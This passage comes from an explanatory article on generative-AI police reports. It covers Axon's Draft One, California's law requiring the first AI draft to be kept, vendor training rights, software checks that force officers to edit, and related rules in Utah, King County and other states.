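EFF has the better argument about the first draft. Readers have a reason to want to know which sentences in a report were written by a machine and kept by the officer, whereas a sentence the officer wrote and then deleted shows only what they considered saying. The comparison with a word processor works better for the versions between the first draft and the final report, which mostly record the officer's own rewriting. The worry about disclosure is weaker still, because a draft causes trouble for prosecutors mainly when it contains something the defence could use.

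In a later article, EFF described how the missing draft could protect a dishonest officer. If an officer's testimony contradicted their report, the officer could say "the AI wrote that", and nobody could easily disprove it. An honest officer also couldn't prove that a mistake had started with the software.

### California's law on keeping the first draft

California's Senate Bill 524, in force since 1 January 2026, requires police departments to keep the draft. The final text, in the California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663*, has four main requirements for reports written wholly or partly with AI:

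- **Disclosure.** The report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote all or part of it.
- **Signature.** The officer must verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
- **First draft.** The department must keep the first text produced solely by AI for as long as it keeps the official report.
- **Audit trail.** For the same period, the department must keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed.

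The law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. Without this rule, if an officer rightly deleted a sentence from a draft, a defence lawyer might present that sentence as the officer's earlier account of events.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), as amended that March, would have created a full edit log. It would have required departments to keep every draft, and the software to keep "all changes made" to the AI's text and record who made each one. The final law requires only the first draft and the official report to be kept, which together make an edit pair but not a record of each change.

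The Peace Officers Research Association of California objected to the cost of keeping drafts and argued that a disclosure on every page would make honest reports look unreliable. Its president later said that narrowing the bill had improved it, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025) reports a modest expected cost, which might exceed $150,000 across about 600 agencies, or $250 per agency at that figure.

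### Whether Axon may learn from the drafts

The law bars a vendor from sharing, selling or otherwise using the information a department provides for AI processing, except for the department's own purposes or under a court order. The law's next paragraph loosens this limit by letting the vendor "access data processed by artificial intelligence" for troubleshooting, reducing bias, "accuracy improvement, or system refinement".

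The amendment that the Assembly committee published in July 2025 did not include this exception. The committee wanted strict limits because it feared that companies might use body-camera data to train other products, such as facial recognition. By September, the exception had been added to the bill.

The final law therefore allows a vendor to use drafts to improve the product, at least by examining them for errors. It probably also allows training on them, since making a model more accurate is an ordinary meaning of "accuracy improvement". However, the law permits the vendor to "access" the data for these purposes and doesn't mention training. It also doesn't specify whether the officer's finished report counts as "data processed by artificial intelligence". The draft fits that description more easily than the officer's corrections do, so permission to train on complete edit pairs is less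 certain. Using the data to build an unrelated product would be harder to justify.

A department's contract can be stricter than the law. According to the committee, Axon and its competitor Truleo said in July 2025 that they restricted such uses unless a department opted in. The user guide mentions collecting feedback through a star rating for the suggested details and a survey for officers who discard a draft, but it doesn't describe any training on officers' edits.

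### What Axon's retention setting keeps

Axon had to build a new feature for Draft One to keep drafts as the bill required. When the governor signed the bill in October 2025, EFF had correctly written that departments would need Axon to change the software for this, unless they saved the drafts themselves or stopped using Draft One. The public defenders who sponsored the bill had told legislators that the software could already do everything required with a change of settings.

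The last chapter of the May 2026 guide describes this feature, which Axon scheduled for December 2025 and offers only in the United States. An administrator can now have the software keep the original draft and can download it later as a plain text file. The software logs when someone downloads or deletes a draft. Departments can also produce a report on all their officers' use of Draft One, which EFF had found no way to do in 2025.

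Retention is off by default, so the draft disappears unless an administrator changes the setting. Axon's reason is that departments should update their policies first, but a department outside California may never turn retention on. The table shows what the software keeps when retention is on.

| Material | Kept with retention on? |
|---|---|
| Original draft, before any editing | Yes |
| Versions saved as the officer edits | No |
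| Details the officer typed or dictated before drafting | No, only a note that they provided some |
| Errors the software inserted as a check | No |
| Automatic headers and footers | No |

The finished report stays in the department's record system. If another company makes that system, Axon may have the draft but not the final text. Copying and pasting causes the same problem for AI scribes.

It is also unclear which draft counts as the original if the officer asks for more than one. The guide defines the original as the initial version, which the officer reviews before inserting it. But an officer can first ask for a longer or shorter version, or discard the draft and add more details, so the version they insert may not be the first one the model wrote. California's law covers the "initial document".

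A California department could also lose a draft it needs in two other ways. It can set the software to delete drafts along with the related recordings, but the law requires the department to keep the draft as long as the report, which may be longer than it keeps the recordings. Axon warns California departments not to use this option. If a department using Axon's record system redacts a report's narrative while partially sealing the record, the software deletes the whole draft unless someone has already downloaded it.

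### Making officers edit

Keeping a draft doesn't ensure that the officer reads it. Draft One has two checks for this, and departments decide whether to use them.

One check in Draft One inserts obvious errors after the officer accepts the draft. Axon's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a criminal sentenced to walk the plank at a community pool. The officer can't submit or copy the report until they remove these sentences. This catches an officer who doesn't read the draft at all, but one who skims it can notice the inserted sentences and still miss a realistic error, such as a wrong street name.

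The other check requires the officer to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. If a report falls short, the department can block it or just show a warning. Deleting words, moving them around and adding text in place of a placeholder all count as changes. Deleting the placeholder itself or removing the inserted errors doesn't count.

Even the lowest threshold is hard to meet when the drafts are good. By a similar measure, at least half of the notes in the scribe pilot described earlier would have fallen short, including many that needed no further correction.

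The software also blocks drafts for felonies and arrests by default, though departments can allow them. An officer could get around this by entering a different type of incident, but the log would show the change. According to EFF, Axon told one department about a bug that had let officers bypass the checks on at least three occasions.

The minimum-change rule would also create a problem for any system that learned from the edits, though this is an inference from how such systems work, not a finding about Draft One. If a 400-word draft needs eight words corrected and the department requires 20% of the words to change, the officer has to change 80 words, 72 of them only to meet the requirement. The officer might swap "stated" for "said" or move a clause to the end of its sentence.

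Supervised fine-tuning would treat all 80 changes as part of the correct answer. Training on preference pairs would teach the model that "said" is better than "stated", although the officer had no such preference. A reward based on the amount of editing would also fail, because the log would never show less editing than the department required, however good the drafts became. Drafts that needed 2% and 18% of their words changed would both show about 20%, so the model would get almost the same reward for each.

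Retraining could even recreate the problem, because if the model learned to write "said", officers would have to find something else to change in the next draft.

The inserted errors would do less harm, because Axon leaves them out of the stored original. If a developer instead logged the text shown on the officer's screen, the model would learn to avoid the inserted sentences about squirrels, which it never wrote. To account for the minimum-change rule, a developer could record each department's setting and train only on edits from departments that require no minimum. Those departments have less assurance that their officers read the drafts, though, so their unedited drafts would be weaker evidence of quality.

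### What a kept draft could show

EFF asks whether the model might mistake "yeah", said only to show that someone is listening, for agreement or a confession. In an invented case, an officer tells a man what a witness saw, and the man says "yeah" as the officer talks. The officer later adds a detail about the man's movements.

| Recording | Draft | Signed report |
|---|---|---|
| The officer describes someone opening a van, and the man says "yeah" | "He admitted opening the van" | "He admitted opening the van" |
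| Nobody mentions a gesture | Nothing | "He reached towards his waistband" |

With only the recording and the report, a court can see that the audio doesn't clearly support either sentence, but not whether the model or the officer wrote them. The draft shows that the model introduced the confession and the officer left it in. It also shows that the officer added the gesture, so she couldn't blame the software for it. She might still be telling the truth about the gesture, and the video might settle that. The draft can't show whether she considered the word "admitted" or didn't notice it.

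This evidence is incomplete. If the officer had typed the gesture into the box for extra details before requesting the draft, the gesture would have appeared in the draft and looked like the model's invention. Axon doesn't store what officers type there, so the court would know only that she had provided some details. Keeping those notes would let the court see what she typed. It would also help a developer, who otherwise can't tell whether the model invented a fact or copied it from the officer.

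A supervisor could learn more by comparing many drafts with the final reports. If the same officer repeatedly added that people had reached for their waistbands, the supervisor could check the videos. Officers who almost never changed anything would also deserve a closer look, but as with clinicians, they may make few edits because the drafts are good or because of automation bias. The supervisor would have to compare some reports with the recordings before judging anyone. A rule requiring a minimum amount of editing would make the number of changes even less reliable as a guide.

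This edit pair would be dangerous training data for the same reasons as a clinician's. Fine-tuning on the report would treat the false confession as correct, and could teach the model to write that someone else had reached for a waistband when no one had said so. In a police report, that invented detail could help justify the use of force.

A filter like the one Jeong and colleagues designed could remove the gesture but not the confession. Errors that officers do correct are more useful. If several departments deleted film or television dialogue from drafts, Axon could train the model to recognise background audio. If officers often added gestures, the software could ask about them before drafting, without guessing the answer.

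These uses are good reasons to keep the first draft, especially since a text file takes up almost no space compared with hours of video. Axon's concern about extra copies is reasonable for sealed and expunged cases, but its record system can already delete a draft when a court orders the report expunged.

### Utah, King County and other states

Utah acted before California but required less. *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025), in force since 7 May 2025, requires a report written with generative AI to include a disclaimer and its author to certify that they have checked it for accuracy. Departments must also have a policy on how staff may use AI. Departments don't have to keep the draft, so a reader may know that AI helped write a report but be unable to tell which parts it wrote.

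A second Utah bill, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required departments to publish whether they used settings that check on officers, such as minimum editing and inserted errors, and whether officers could turn them off. Breaking these rules would not have made a report inadmissible. According to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), the Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but the House struck its enacting clause on 6 March 2026, so it did not become law.

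Prosecutors can also set conditions, because police need them to take cases. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police in a memo that it would not accept any narrative written with AI assistance, though it hoped such reports would become reliable soon. EFF urged other prosecutors to do the same. In California's Santa Clara County, before the state law existed, the district attorney only suggested that police disclose their use of Draft One in each report.

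EFF predicted at the end of 2025 that many more states would regulate or ban AI-written reports. The research organisation CNA (2026) compared four states' approaches to police AI. Texas emphasises public disclosure and the right to have a person review an automated decision, while Colorado restricts high-risk uses and requires yearly impact assessments. Utah has added rules on how agencies buy AI systems. In CNA's summary, only California's approach includes keeping drafts.
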